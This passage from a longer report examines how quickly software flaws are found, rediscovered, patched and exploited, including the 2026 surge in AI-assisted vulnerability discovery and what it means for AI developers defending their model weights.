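where k is a constant that depends on the program and on the range of the tests. After t tests, testers have found nearly all the bugs with rates well above 1/t. Bugs with rates far below 1/t turn up too seldom to matter yet. The failures come from the bugs in between, and when testers have cleared those there is another, slightly better hidden group behind them. An earlier study of IBM's mainframe operating systems had measured the same slow decline.

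The number of bugs left then falls with the logarithm of the amount of testing, so each tenfold increase in testing removes about the same number. After one tenfold increase, a defender needs another to get the same benefit.

This also changes the contest between Paddy and Brian. If bugs are spread across rates in the way that produces k/t, Paddy finds k × ln(1 + a/d) bugs that Brian has missed, where a is Paddy's hours and d is Brian's. Because only the ratio of their hours matters, a tool that speeds up both searches equally doesn't change this number, whether the factor is 10 or 10,000. Under this model, a defender can still win by having much more search capacity than the attacker, or by having better search first.

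Another observation by Brady and colleagues is directly relevant to AI. A team testing a program soon stops finding much, but a different tester who takes over often finds important bugs quite quickly, because the first team was never going to find bugs outside its focus. A discovery rate that has dropped nearly to zero may therefore mean that the program is clean, or only that one group's methods no longer find new bugs.

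### What the counts showed

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2005), Rescorla looked for a decline in the number of vulnerabilities found over time. He used the May 2003 edition of ICAT, a US government index built on the CVE list, and picked four releases that had little code in common: Windows NT 4.0 (111 known vulnerabilities), Solaris 2.5.1 (106), Red Hat Linux 7.0 (51) and FreeBSD 4.0 (39). For each, he counted the vulnerabilities found in every quarter after its release and fitted a straight line and a decaying curve. Neither fit showed a significant trend in any of the four, and the Windows figures were so irregular that he could not fit the curve.

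Rescorla then grouped about 1,400 vulnerabilities by the year programmers introduced them. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only 1999's showed a clear decline, with discoveries halving roughly every 20 months. His simplifying assumptions, such as that patches never add new flaws, would generally exaggerate a decline, which makes the lack of one more striking. But the samples were small, and three of the four releases did trend downwards, though not steeply enough to rule out chance. He concluded that the data could not exclude a constant rate of discovery, which is a weaker claim than that the rate is constant.

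Ozment and Schechter answered him in *Milk or Wine* (2006) by studying a single system with more accurate dates for its flaws. They chose OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put unusual emphasis on security, reasoning that if even OpenBSD showed no decline in the rate of discovery, less careful projects presumably wouldn't either. They collected seven and a half years of reports and read old versions of the code by hand to find out when each flaw first appeared. Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already present in the starting version, released in May 1998. Fifty-one of those 87 were found during the first six release periods, which lasted about six months each, and 21 during the last six. They found strong statistical evidence of a decline, but it was slow, with a median lifetime of at least 2.6 years for these old flaws.

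At least 61% of the lines in the last version studied had not changed since the first. If the old flaws in that code are running out, most of the system is getting safer without anybody rewriting it.

As both papers acknowledge, a vulnerability report doesn't show how many people were looking, for how long, or how skilled they were. If researchers lose interest in an old program, fewer reports come in and the program appears to be running out of flaws. *Software Security Economics* (Neuhaus and Plattner, 2012) found a related pattern at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, where the number of people committing fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of vulnerabilities fixed. Ozment and Schechter also had to count some bundles of fixes as one vulnerability, which they warn could make depletion look faster than it was.

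Later work supports their result without making it much stronger. Ozment's *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* gave an earlier estimate for OpenBSD, but according to a note now on the paper, depletion starts later and goes more slowly than he estimated. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, by Shi, Zou and colleagues, extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and added nine years of Firefox. Both became less vulnerable with time, although newer developers did not necessarily write more secure code. So where developers keep hunting for flaws in code they mostly don't change, the old flaws do seem to become fewer, over years rather than months.

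### How often two people find the same flaw

Besides counting reports, researchers can estimate how many flaws are left by checking how often independent searchers find the same ones. If one person finds 5% of a program's flaws, about 5% of the flaws a second person finds should be ones the first also found. A low rediscovery rate therefore suggests that the program has many flaws relative to the amount of searching. Biologists estimate fish populations in a similar way, by marking some fish and checking what share of a later catch is marked.

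The best-known figure for how long zero-days last comes from *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study by the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation. Ablon and Bogart obtained private records, of a kind outsiders almost never see, from a group that finds zero-days and builds exploits for them. The data covered 14 years and more than 200 exploits, and over half of the underlying vulnerabilities were still publicly unknown. An exploit and its vulnerability lasted 6.9 years on average after the group found the flaw. A quarter lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. Once the group had a usable flaw, it took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit.

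In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of the group's stockpile. Over 90 days the figure was under 1%, and over the whole 14 years it was 40%. The average lifetime of 6.9 years implies a higher yearly rate, about 13.5%, if the risk of discovery is constant. The 5.7% is a median across years that varied a great deal, so a range of roughly 5% to 14% is a safer reading of the study than one precise rate.

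Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, got a higher figure from a larger and more open dataset. They examined 2,679 vulnerability records, nearly all of high or critical severity, from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and the encryption library OpenSSL. They counted a vulnerability as rediscovered if a second, independent party reported it before the public learned of it. This had happened to 12.7% of them:

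| Software | Records | Rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 1,798 | 10.8% |
| Android | 352 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 472 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 57 | 3.5% |

These figures correct an earlier version that relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicates, some of which came from Google's automatic testing system reporting the same bug twice. The OpenSSL rate is probably too low. Two parties found Heartbleed, OpenSSL's most famous flaw, within days of each other in 2014, but the project's records credit only one.

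The gap between the studies is widest over short periods. After three months, the rediscovery rate was 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android, compared with less than 1% for RAND's stockpile. This is partly because the studies covered different kinds of flaws. RAND's group kept flaws it could use in real operations, and most were in closed products such as Microsoft's. Herr and colleagues studied open-source programs whose makers pay for reports, where many people search the same code at the same time, often with the same tools, such as fuzzers, which feed junk data to software until it crashes. The bug-reporting firm Bugcrowd gave them figures showing a rediscovery rate of 16.9% for its most severe bugs and 28.1% for the next level down, which suggests that flaws that are easier to find are rediscovered more often.

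The two studies also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted a rediscovery when any two people reported the same flaw to the software's maker. RAND counted one when a flaw that a skilled private group already held turned up in public. Neither count could include a second attacker who found the flaw and kept quiet. Clary (2017), in *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, points out that critics of government stockpiles fear this event most, and that hackers can also steal an exploit without rediscovering anything. For someone worried about a state breaking into an AI company, the RAND figure is probably the better starting point, because that attacker would choose flaws much as the private group in RAND's study did. The higher figures fit criminals who use whatever flaws are easiest to find.

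Rescorla showed why these percentages matter to the person who finds a flaw. Disclosing it leads to attacks on people who are slow to patch, at a cost C_pub. Keeping quiet costs nothing unless an attacker rediscovers the flaw, which happens with probability p and adds a period of secret attacks, at a cost C_priv. Disclosure reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

If p is 40%, RAND's rate over 14 years, the secret attacks have to be at least 1.5 times as harmful as the public ones. If p is 5.7%, they have to be more than 16 times as harmful. Searching for flaws to disclose them is therefore easiest to justify when other people are likely to find the same flaws, and AI has probably made such rediscovery more common. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey led from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, reports that three parties found the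 same flaw in the web language PHP within six weeks in October 2026. Attackers were trying to use it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

### Removing a whole class at once

Anderson's idea of a single fix for many bugs has had one large success. In older languages such as C and C++, programmers must make sure that a program reads and writes only the memory it is supposed to use, and attackers have long exploited their mistakes. *Memory-safe* languages such as Rust prevent most of these mistakes automatically. Google, which develops Android, has been writing more of its new code in them. According to Lbath and colleagues, memory-safety bugs fell from 76% of vulnerabilities in the Android platform in 2019 to below 20% in 2025. They graded the evidence for 15 kinds of defence and rated it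 strong only for this one.

It is much more likely that memory bugs became scarcer than that their share fell only because other vulnerabilities became more common. Out of every 100 vulnerabilities in 2019, 76 involved memory and 24 did not. If the 76 had not fallen, the 24 would have had to rise to more than 304, nearly thirteenfold, to bring the memory share below 20%.

Changing the language directly affects only new code. Programmers got this result without rewriting all the old code, which fits the OpenBSD finding that the number of flaws in unchanged code gradually falls. When a project stops adding a certain kind of flaw, a finite number remain, and programmers can reduce that number through ordinary bug-finding and code replacement. This is the most encouraging evidence that flaws can be depleted, but the result depended on no longer adding new flaws as well as on searching for existing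 ones.

However, old code is safer only against the searches people have already tried. In the second half of 2026, serious flaws began to turn up much more often in the code that had survived the longest.

### The flood of 2026

*Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of new CVEs for the year passed 100,000 on 13 November 2026. Lbath and colleagues counted 89,749 from January to October, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly figure rose from 4,302 in January to 16,949 in October. Before June, Microsoft had been issuing about 100 security advisories a month. Dontje gives totals of 975 for September and 1,415 for October. The October total is more than Microsoft would have issued in a year at the old rate.

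Several details suggest that much of this increase is real discovery, though more reporting doesn't always mean more finding. The share of CVEs rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in July to October 2026, and it also rose when Lbath and colleagues compared the same issuers and the same types of flaw. If people had just been reporting trivial bugs they used to ignore, the share should have fallen. In software whose age the researchers could establish, serious flaws at least ten years old turned up 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025. Most of that rise followed the general increase, and outside the Linux kernel they could date only 2% or 3% of records, so it shows that old code still contained many undiscovered flaws, not that it was especially bad.

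AI's contribution to this is harder to determine. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the year's records name an AI system as the finder, but that is a minimum because most records name no tool. The timing is consistent with a role for AI, as are the results of individual systems. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the flaws that Anthropic's Mythos Preview reported and confirmed 90.6% of them, in code that experts and fuzzers had examined for years. Mythos Preview behaved like the fresh tester that Brady and colleagues described, except that it could be set to work on almost any program.

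A search can't produce fourteen times as many findings from a nearly empty stock of flaws, so by 2025 human researchers had evidently left a great many for a better searcher to find. The slow declines that Ozment and Schechter and others measured were real, but they showed people running out of flaws they could find with the tools they had.

It is less clear whether AI tools are now running out of flaws to find. Dontje expects the number of new findings to level off and then fall, because most come from a backlog of old code in widely used products, and nobody is adding to that code. Dontje notes that when researchers discovered new types of bug in the past, the count jumped and later declined. On 9 November the news site The Register reported that Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, saw signs that the flood of AI-prompted patches had peaked. Hendrix and Faler list that report alongside one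 from five days later, in which Anthropic's deputy security chief, Jason Clinton, predicted a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months.

Torvalds is well placed to judge the Linux kernel, and the kernel is a likely place for an early peak because so many people have used AI models to search it for flaws. His view is weaker evidence about the thousands of projects that have had less attention. Across all software, Lbath and colleagues found that the count was still rising in October and saw "no sign of exhaustion so far" in the code they could date.

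Records that credit a finder may show an early hint of diminishing returns. There were 2.6 times as many different finders as in the previous year but only 2.1 times as many records, so each finder was credited with about a fifth fewer on average. But 70% of the credits went to people who had never received one before, and beginners might find fewer flaws each even if the supply were endless. A fall in the number of flaws that the same model finds in the same program per hour of computing would be much better evidence.

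For the stock to shrink, somebody also has to fix the flaws that are found. By November, maintainers had fixed the flaws in 25% of the 1,871 reports that Anthropic sent them after a security firm's review, and in 5% of the 3,216 it sent directly. Large companies searching their own code did far better. Software makers' CVE records for their own products rose 2.8 times in 2026, while records from outsiders such as independent researchers rose 1.6 times, which suggests that the owners of code have gained the most from AI search so far. The reports that haven't led to fixes, like Brian's, have made flaws known without shrinking the stock, and anyone who learns of those flaws has less searching to do.

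### New code and the head start

Dontje's prediction depends on developers building AI checking into the way they write new software. An example shows why this matters. Suppose programmers add 1,000 serious flaws a year to some body of code, and searchers find and fix a tenth of the stock each year. The stock settles at 10,000, where the number of flaws fixed each year equals the number added. If better tools then let searchers find and fix half the stock each year, they find 5,000 in the first year. After that, the stock shrinks towards 2,000, and the yearly number of finds drops back to 1,000.

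In the long run, then, the number of flaws found each year equals the number added, however good the search is. In this example, the stock would be a fifth of its former size even though CVE counts had returned to their old level. But if AI tools also lead programmers to produce three times as much code with the same density of flaws, searchers will keep finding 3,000 a year and the stock will settle at 6,000, which cancels half the benefit of the better search.

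The density of flaws in AI-written code is therefore as important as the power of AI search, but there is less evidence about it, and most of that evidence concerns repairs. On one benchmark that Lbath and colleagues cite, a language model working alone introduced new vulnerabilities while trying to fix old ones. OpenAI's repair system, which checks its own patches, did much better, and its users had to withdraw only 0.53% of the fixes. Neither result may predict how many flaws a large new feature would have before anyone has attacked it, because a repair is small and can be tested against a known flaw. Flaw density also varied widely in human-written code, with the code added in different OpenBSD versions having between 0 and 33 reported vulnerabilities per million lines.

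Checking and writing code both cost less than they used to. A company that uses AI for both could end up with safer products than before. But if it uses AI only to write code faster, new flaws will replace the ones it fixes, and they will spread to other companies through shared components.

Under the k/t model, the outcome depends on how long only defenders have the better tools, since equal search by both sides doesn't change the balance between them. Anthropic gave partners access to Mythos Preview in April 2026. In August a developer released GLM 5.3, an *open-weight* model, which means anyone can download its weights. In Anthropic's own comparison, GLM 5.3 built complete exploits for browser flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. GLM 5.3 also developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only the information that was public when each release came out.

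Four months may be an unusually short lag. Lbath and colleagues estimate that open-weight models are about eight months behind closed ones across twelve security benchmarks. On real software, an open-weight system took almost 14 months to match the first closed system that found flaws unaided with an expert's accuracy. They consider the 14 months an upper limit because it depends on when somebody documented the result.

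To find 90% of a fixed stock of flaws in four months, defenders would have to find 44% of what was left every month. With eight months, they would need to find 25%. At either pace, a steady search would find noticeably fewer flaws each month. But the number of CVEs was still climbing in October, two months after GLM 5.3 came out. Defenders clearly had not finished when attackers got a comparable tool, though the rise doesn't show that they had barely started, because the amount of searching was growing too.

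The head start helped some software more than other software. AI developers rely on operating systems and browsers whose makers have searched hard for flaws and can ship their own fixes. They also rely on many small libraries whose volunteer maintainers have a backlog of unread reports. Discovery rates from before 2026 may soon be too high for the well-maintained software, but they are probably too low for the rest for at least the next year or two, and attackers can choose which software to search.

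## How fast flaws are patched and how many are attacked

A fix protects only the computers that have installed it. It also helps attackers, who can find the flaw by comparing the old and new versions of the program. Finding so many flaws in 2026 could therefore make users safer or less safe, depending on whether they install the fixes before attackers learn to use the flaws.

Attackers leave nearly all software flaws alone. Among flaws with evidence of attacks, attackers in 2025 began using a flaw on average seven days before a patch existed, and organisations took a median of 43 days to finish patching one.

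### Forty-three days to finish

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026), the US telecoms company's yearly study of security incidents, tracks how organisations fix the flaws on CISA's list of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs), which they have the most reason to fix. The median time to fix one completely was 43 days, up from 32 the year before. Organisations completely fixed 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38%. The news site CyberScoop reports that Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations.

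Organisations completely fixed only 26% of the flaws, so the 43-day median can't cover all the flaws and presumably covers only the ones they fixed. If so, they had completely fixed only about 13% of all the flaws within 43 days, and the median makes patching look faster than it is.

Some of Verizon's evidence comes from Qualys, a company that sells tools for finding and fixing flaws. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, describes more than a billion Qualys records, which count instances (one flaw on one system). Four weeks after CISA added a flaw to its list, 35% of instances were still open in 2025, up from 27% in 2024. About 9% had no prospect of being closed soon. Organisations probably close flaws that aren't on the list more slowly, since CISA hasn't told anyone those are urgent.

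Organisations slipped because they had more to patch. The number of instances rose from 68.7 million to 527.3 million over the four years Qualys studied, partly because CISA kept adding flaws to the list. Organisations closed about nine times as many instances within four weeks at the end of that period as at the start. The share still open after four weeks was 35% in 2025, which was worse than the year before but better than the 45% (31 million instances) in the first year.

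Abbasi also gives a median of nine days from detecting an instance to closing it, which seems to contradict Verizon's 43. The two figures can both be right, because fixing one machine is quicker than fixing all of them. Suppose an organisation has a flaw on 20 machines, and each unpatched machine has an even chance of getting the fix in any nine-day period. The chance that all 20 have it after t days is

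(1 − 2^(−t/9))^20

The chance that all 20 machines are patched reaches one half after about 44 days. An attacker may need only one unpatched machine, so this slower figure is the better guide to risk. If every machine had the same chance of being patched each day, only about 12% of instances would still be open after four weeks. In practice 35% are, which suggests that organisations patch some machines in days and leave others for months.

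Verizon suggests that there may be a limit to how fast organisations can patch. Even at their best, they fix only 30% to 40% of KEV instances in the first week, according to a passage that the security firm runZero quotes from the full report. Abbasi attributes the limit to human triage, approvals and fixed maintenance windows, and concludes that only automatic patching can exceed it. Qualys has an interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible, since a browser that updates itself doesn't have to wait for approval.

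### Minus seven days to attack

The other average is time-to-exploit, which Mandiant, the part of Google that investigates break-ins, counts from the day a patch comes out. It was 63 days in 2018–19 and 32 days in 2021–22, according to SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant*. It fell to five days in 2023 and minus one in 2024, and Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, estimates it at minus seven for 2025.

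The 2023 figure comes from Mandiant's analysis of 138 exploited flaws disclosed that year, according to Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*. Attackers exploited 97 of them as zero-days and the other 41 as n-days. They exploited 12% of the n-days within a day, 29% within a week and 56% within a month, according to CPO Magazine.

An average like this can fall even if attackers get no faster, because zero-days can become a larger share of the total. Suppose attackers start using zero-days an average of 30 days before the patch and n-days an average of 40 days after it. If half the flaws are zero-days, the overall average is five days after the patch. If 70% are, it is nine days before the patch. In 2023, zero-days made up more of the total, and attackers also got faster at using n-days.

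A single case can also change a mean a lot. If investigators learned that attackers had used one of the 138 flaws two years earlier than previously thought, the 2023 average would drop by 5.3 days, which is more than the average itself.

The most important limitation of the average is that it leaves out flaws nobody attacks, because they have no time-to-exploit. It would be the same whether attackers used 138 flaws out of 1,000 or 138 out of 100,000, so it doesn't measure the chance that attackers will use a newly disclosed flaw. For the same reason, it would be a mistake to subtract minus seven from 43 and conclude that a typical flaw leaves organisations exposed for 50 days. The subtraction would also mix a mean with a median, and two different groups of flaws.

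Other companies measure different intervals and get very different results. The security firm Rapid7 found an average of three days between disclosure and exploitation for severe flaws in the third quarter of 2026 (Pogorelec, 2026, *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*). Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* measures the time until a flaw joined CISA's list. For 2025 the median was 5 days and the mean 28.5, evidently because a few slow cases pulled the mean up. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) reports a median of 80 days from the publication of a CVE to the first evidence of exploitation, down from 120 in 2025. It includes flaws of every age, some of them public for more than four years before anyone reported an attack.

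Installing a patch quickly is worthwhile even when attackers have already used the flaw, because others usually follow. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* describes a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint server that at least two groups used before the patch in July 2025 and three more used afterwards. An organisation that patched at once was safe from the later groups, unless an earlier one had already got in.

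### The small share that attackers use

VulnCheck found the first evidence of exploitation for 495 CVEs in the first half of 2026. That was 1.4% of the number of CVEs published in that period, down from a peak of 2.7% in the second half of 2023. Of the 495, 148 had been public for more than a year, so this ratio isn't quite the share of new flaws that attackers used. The share is about 0.5% if we count only the 191 with evidence of exploitation before publication or within 31 days of it.

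*Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, September 2026) gave a lower share than VulnCheck. Markovic (2026), in *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want*, reports that Google saw attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed from January to August (one in 431). Excluding older flaws from VulnCheck's figure removes much of the difference between the two companies' figures.

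| Source | Flaws attacked | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck, first half of 2026 | 495, of any age | about 35,000 CVEs published | 1.4% |
| VulnCheck, flaws found with AI | 14 | 1,061 | 1.3% |
| Markovic, on Google's count to August 2026 | 141 | about 61,000 CVEs disclosed | 0.23% |
| Dontje, on Microsoft's September advisories | 3 | 975 | 0.3% |

Attacks have grown much more slowly than discoveries. Rosendahl (2026), writing for Talos in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, reports that at the end of September published flaws (CVEs) were up 105% on a year earlier, while flaws known to have been exploited (KEVs) were up 37%. KEVs had risen 30% the year before. VulnCheck's count of CVEs attacked within 31 days of publication barely changed, from 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025 to roughly 200 in the first half of 2026. The earlier figures also appear to be half-year counts.

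Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited severe flaws in the third quarter. Pogorelec quotes Christiaan Beek, Rapid7's head of intelligence, as saying that an explosion in exploitation to match the one in the discovery of flaws "hasn't materialized". Only 8% of the threat reports Rapid7 followed described attackers using AI in an operation.

Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, concludes that attackers use flaws found with AI about as often as any others (1.3% compared with 1.4%). But the 1.4% includes attacks on old flaws, and most of the flaws credited to AI are presumably recent. The 0.5% may be a fairer comparison, and it would mean that attackers use AI-found flaws more than twice as often. This is only a possibility worth checking, because the 1.3% is based on just 14 cases and the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7% to 2.2%.

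Google's data give a reason to expect a difference. Half of the flaws that Google thought AI had found let an attacker run code remotely, compared with 26% of the others. Google rated 39% of these flaws as low risk, compared with 69% of the rest. The researchers attribute this largely to the choice of targets, since research programmes tend to aim AI tools at sensitive infrastructure.

Anthropic's own findings are an even smaller sample. Garrity counted 126 published CVEs from the more than 23,000 findings the company reported, and attackers had used one of the 126. That one should be compared with the 126 because most of the other findings were not yet public, so attackers would have had to discover them independently. Garrity considers the danger from AI-assisted discovery "overhyped", but the data behind the count ended in June, before anyone could download GLM 5.3.

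### Attacks that nobody has noticed yet

The share of recent flaws known to be exploited is low partly because it was measured too soon. Dontje reported three exploited flaws among Microsoft's 975 September advisories about six weeks after Microsoft published them. In VulnCheck's data, only 39% of exploited flaws had evidence of attacks within 31 days. If Microsoft's flaws follow the same pattern, the count will eventually rise from three to about eight. That is still under 1%, so slow reporting of this kind doesn't overturn the reassuring view.

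Revisions to past counts have been small. *A review of zero-day in-the-wild exploits in 2023* (Stone and Sadowski, 2024) reported Google's first count of 97 zero-days that attackers used in 2023. A year later the figure was 98, according to Scoop's *Enterprise Security In The Crosshairs*, and Google Threat Intelligence Group now puts it at 100. The count for 2024 has risen from 75 to 78.

Those revisions can include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed, and spies are much harder to notice than criminals, who have to announce themselves if they want a ransom. Kutscher reports that intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days in Mandiant's 2025 investigations, but for 122 days in espionage cases. Intruders using BRICKSTORM, a program that hides on network equipment, went undetected for nearly 400 days. At the 122-day median, an espionage break-in from September 2026 would come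 to light in January 2027. Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days, so by then they may be unable to tell which flaw the intruder used.

The low shares of flaws attacked are therefore better evidence about crime than about espionage. The figures for late 2026 are still very incomplete for an AI developer worried about foreign governments.

### More attacks in total

The danger to an organisation depends on the number of flaws that attackers use, which can grow even when those flaws are a small share of all the flaws reported. If the number of CVEs doubles and the share that attackers use halves, the danger from new flaws stays about the same, but the people who sort through the reports have twice as many to read.

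The number of exploited flaws has grown. Google counted 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two thirds. Flaws that Google rates as high risk went from 28 to 75, so their monthly rate roughly quadrupled. VulnCheck's total rose by only 10% from one half-year to the next. All of these counts show an increase, but they differ too much to put much confidence in any single growth rate.

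Longer trends are harder to trust. Rapid7 reports that the number of newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation rose twentyfold, from 7 in 2022 to 146 in 2025. Much of that rise may come from Rapid7 and others getting better at confirming attacks. Google knew of 63 zero-days that attackers used in 2022, nine times Rapid7's count for that year, and Rapid7's narrower criteria probably don't explain the whole gap.

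In Verizon's figures, the median number of KEVs an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to roughly 16 in a year. If an organisation with 16 completely fixed 26% of them, about 12 were still open on at least one machine. That is far fewer than the tens of thousands of CVEs published in the same year, but attackers have tried to use each of the 12 somewhere.

### Working backwards from a patch

Programmers have long been able to find a flaw by studying its fix. The Chinese firm that wrote about the Log4j flaw on WeChat may have done this with Apache's trial version. The work used to need a specialist who could read the changed code, guess the mistake in the old code and write code to exploit it. A language model can now do much of this work cheaply for hundreds of patches at a time.

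Google's researchers say "it is possible" that this explains the growth in attacks, and their counts fit that explanation. Zero-days rose from about 8 a month in 2025 to 11 a month in 2026. By subtraction, n-days rose from fewer than three a month to between six and seven, so they account for more than half of the increase. This pattern could appear because attackers had become better at learning from patches and only a little better at finding flaws themselves, or because they had more patches to choose from.

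Greig recounts Google's main example, a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software that was found by an AI research agent and disclosed in February 2026. One group of attackers was using it within four days, and five more within seven. Even the best organisations fix only 30% to 40% of KEV instances in the first week, so most of the vulnerable machines at a typical BeyondTrust customer could still have been unpatched when the sixth group began using the flaw.

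VulnCheck's steady count of early attacks is evidence against a general speed-up in attacks, at least until June 2026. Mandiant likewise did not consider AI a direct cause of breaches in 2025. AI's effect on attacks may be small, or it may have begun too recently to appear in these reports.

The reason attackers used so few flaws in the past also matters. Help Net Security reports that 72% of the 2023 flaws with public exploit code had no known attacks. Mandiant found that the difficulty of an attack and the value of the target predicted exploitation better than publicity did. Attackers quickly exploited a flaw in a WordPress payments plug-in, where the attack was easy to automate. They took much longer to exploit one in Fortinet's network equipment, despite immediate publicity and public exploits, because they had to get past several layers of memory protection.

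If most flaws went unused mainly because they were hard to exploit, AI should raise the share that attackers use, and the old figure of about 1% will be too low. If attackers already had more easy flaws than they could use, extra ones will make little difference. In Rapid7's third-quarter data, 34 of the 43 flaws required neither a login nor any action by the victim. This offers some support for the second explanation, since attackers still seem to have plenty of easy targets. But a state that wants one particular company's secrets may not find an easy flaw there, so the difficulty of exploiting the harder ones matters a great deal to that attacker.

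### The cost of haste

Patching everything at once is risky because a hurried fix can be incomplete, as Apache's first fix for Log4j was, and a bad patch can stop a working system. Some outages in November 2026 were linked to rushed patches, but estimating how often such patches fail would also require a count of those that caused no trouble.

A simple calculation shows when it pays to wait. Suppose one patch in 200 causes an outage, a breach costs 20 times as much as an outage, and an organisation that waits a week will hear about any bad patch from others. Waiting then saves 1/200, or 0.005, of the cost of an outage. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance of attackers using the flaw that week and, if they do, a 1% chance that they break into this organisation with it. The expected cost of waiting is

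20 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.002

so it makes sense to wait. Once somebody confirms that attacks are under way, the first 1% becomes 100%, and the cost of waiting rises to 0.2, which is 40 times what it saves.

CISA's June 2026 rules follow similar logic. They require federal agencies to patch a flaw in as little as three days if there is evidence of exploitation, if attackers could automate an attack, if the flaw gives attackers a lot of control, or if it is on a machine exposed to the internet. Agencies have longer to patch other flaws.

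The answer changes if a breach could do 1,000 times as much damage as an outage, as the theft of a leading model's weights might. The expected loss from waiting a week is then 0.1, even for a flaw that nobody has attacked yet. A developer facing that risk should accept some outages to patch quickly, at least on the machines that give access to the weights. It can also install a patch on a few machines first and on the rest within hours if nothing breaks, which removes much of the conflict between speed and caution.

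### Do slow patchers suffer most?

Attackers keep using old flaws because some organisations never fix them. Rosendahl found that a third of known exploited vulnerabilities (KEVs) had CVE identifiers from 2025 or earlier, and in VulnCheck's data 30% of newly exploited flaws had been public for over a year. The Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, say attackers have the most success within two years of a flaw's disclosure (advisory excerpted in Schneier on Security, *Most of 2023's Top Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Zero-Days*, 2024). After that, the flaw becomes less useful as more systems get the patch.

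Organisations that patch slowly probably suffer most of the damage from ordinary crime, in which attackers scan the internet and break into whatever is open. If attacks begin four days after a patch is released and continue at a steady rate, an organisation that patches on day 7 is exposed for 3 days, and one that patches on day 90 is exposed for 86 days, about 29 times as long. The evidence is indirect, because it concerns the age of flaws. A direct test would compare breach rates at organisations of similar size and value that patch quickly and slowly.

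Earlier attacks reduce the advantage of patching fast. If attacks begin seven days before the patch, the same two organisations are exposed for 14 days and 97 days, and the ratio falls from 29 to about 7. The slow organisation is exposed for only slightly longer than before, but the fast one is exposed for nearly five times as long, so the trend in Mandiant's average is worst for organisations that already patch quickly.

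These include the leading AI developers, if they are as careful as they should be. They also can't count on slower companies to draw attackers away. A criminal who fails to get into one company can try another, but someone who wants a particular model's weights has to attack a company that holds them.

### An AI developer's servers and its suppliers

A company that runs its models on servers it controls can repair its service for every customer at once, while most software makers have to wait for customers to update. Repairing the model itself is a different problem. Markovic notes that cloud companies often fix flaws this way without asking for a CVE number, so the public record contains few of these quick repairs. Verizon's 43 days may therefore be too pessimistic for an AI developer's hosted service.

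The developer has less control over code it gets from others. It can't install a fix until somebody writes one, and a fix to a shared component may have to pass through several suppliers first. Suppose a library's maintainers publish a fix, two suppliers in turn each take ten days to include it in their products, and the developer then installs it in two days. The developer's patch latency is only two days, but it has been exposed for 22, because attackers could study the fix as soon as it was published. Halving the developer's own delay would reduce the exposure to 21 days.

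Suppliers can also be slow to correct settings, even though this requires no patch. Verizon looked at the cloud accounts of organisations' suppliers and partners. Only 23% of these outside companies had completely fixed missing or badly configured multifactor authentication, which requires proof of identity beyond a password. Resolving half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months.

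Specialised AI software adds more flaws. Google tracked 2,076 in AI-related programs between January 2025 and August 2026, over 1,500 of them from 2026. Of the 2026 flaws, half were in tools that coordinate AI agents, and 212 were in programs that run models and deliver their answers. Nearly a quarter of those 212 involved connections that didn't check who was calling, or servers that outsiders could trick into contacting other machines. These mistakes are familiar from ordinary software, which supports the view that AI systems inherit its problems.

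Attackers have begun to use such flaws. VulnCheck counted 28 exploited vulnerabilities in AI products in the first half of 2026. It also runs honeypots, which are decoy computers set up to record attacks. On some that ran Langflow, a tool for building AI agents, attackers collected passwords and access keys, probably including keys to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and tried to reach other computers. Two of the Langflow flaws they used weren't on CISA's list. Of the 61 newly exploited flaws that VulnCheck saw attackers use on its honeypots, only 12 were on the list. An AI developer that waits for CISA to list a flaw before rushing to patch it will be late for many of the flaws that concern it most.

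The developer will also have routers and other network equipment that it didn't build and can't easily inspect. Espionage groups favour these devices, which usually can't run the monitoring software that protects ordinary computers, and Mandiant found such groups using zero-days to get into them. Faster patching can't stop attacks that happen before a patch exists, so the developer has to limit what an intruder can reach from a compromised device. It also has to keep logs for much longer than 90 days so that it can later find out what the intruder took.

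## How often organisations are breached

Published figures for the share of organisations that suffer a breach in a year range from about 1% to nearly 70%, mostly because researchers differ in what they count as a breach and which organisations they include.

### From phishing emails to stolen secrets

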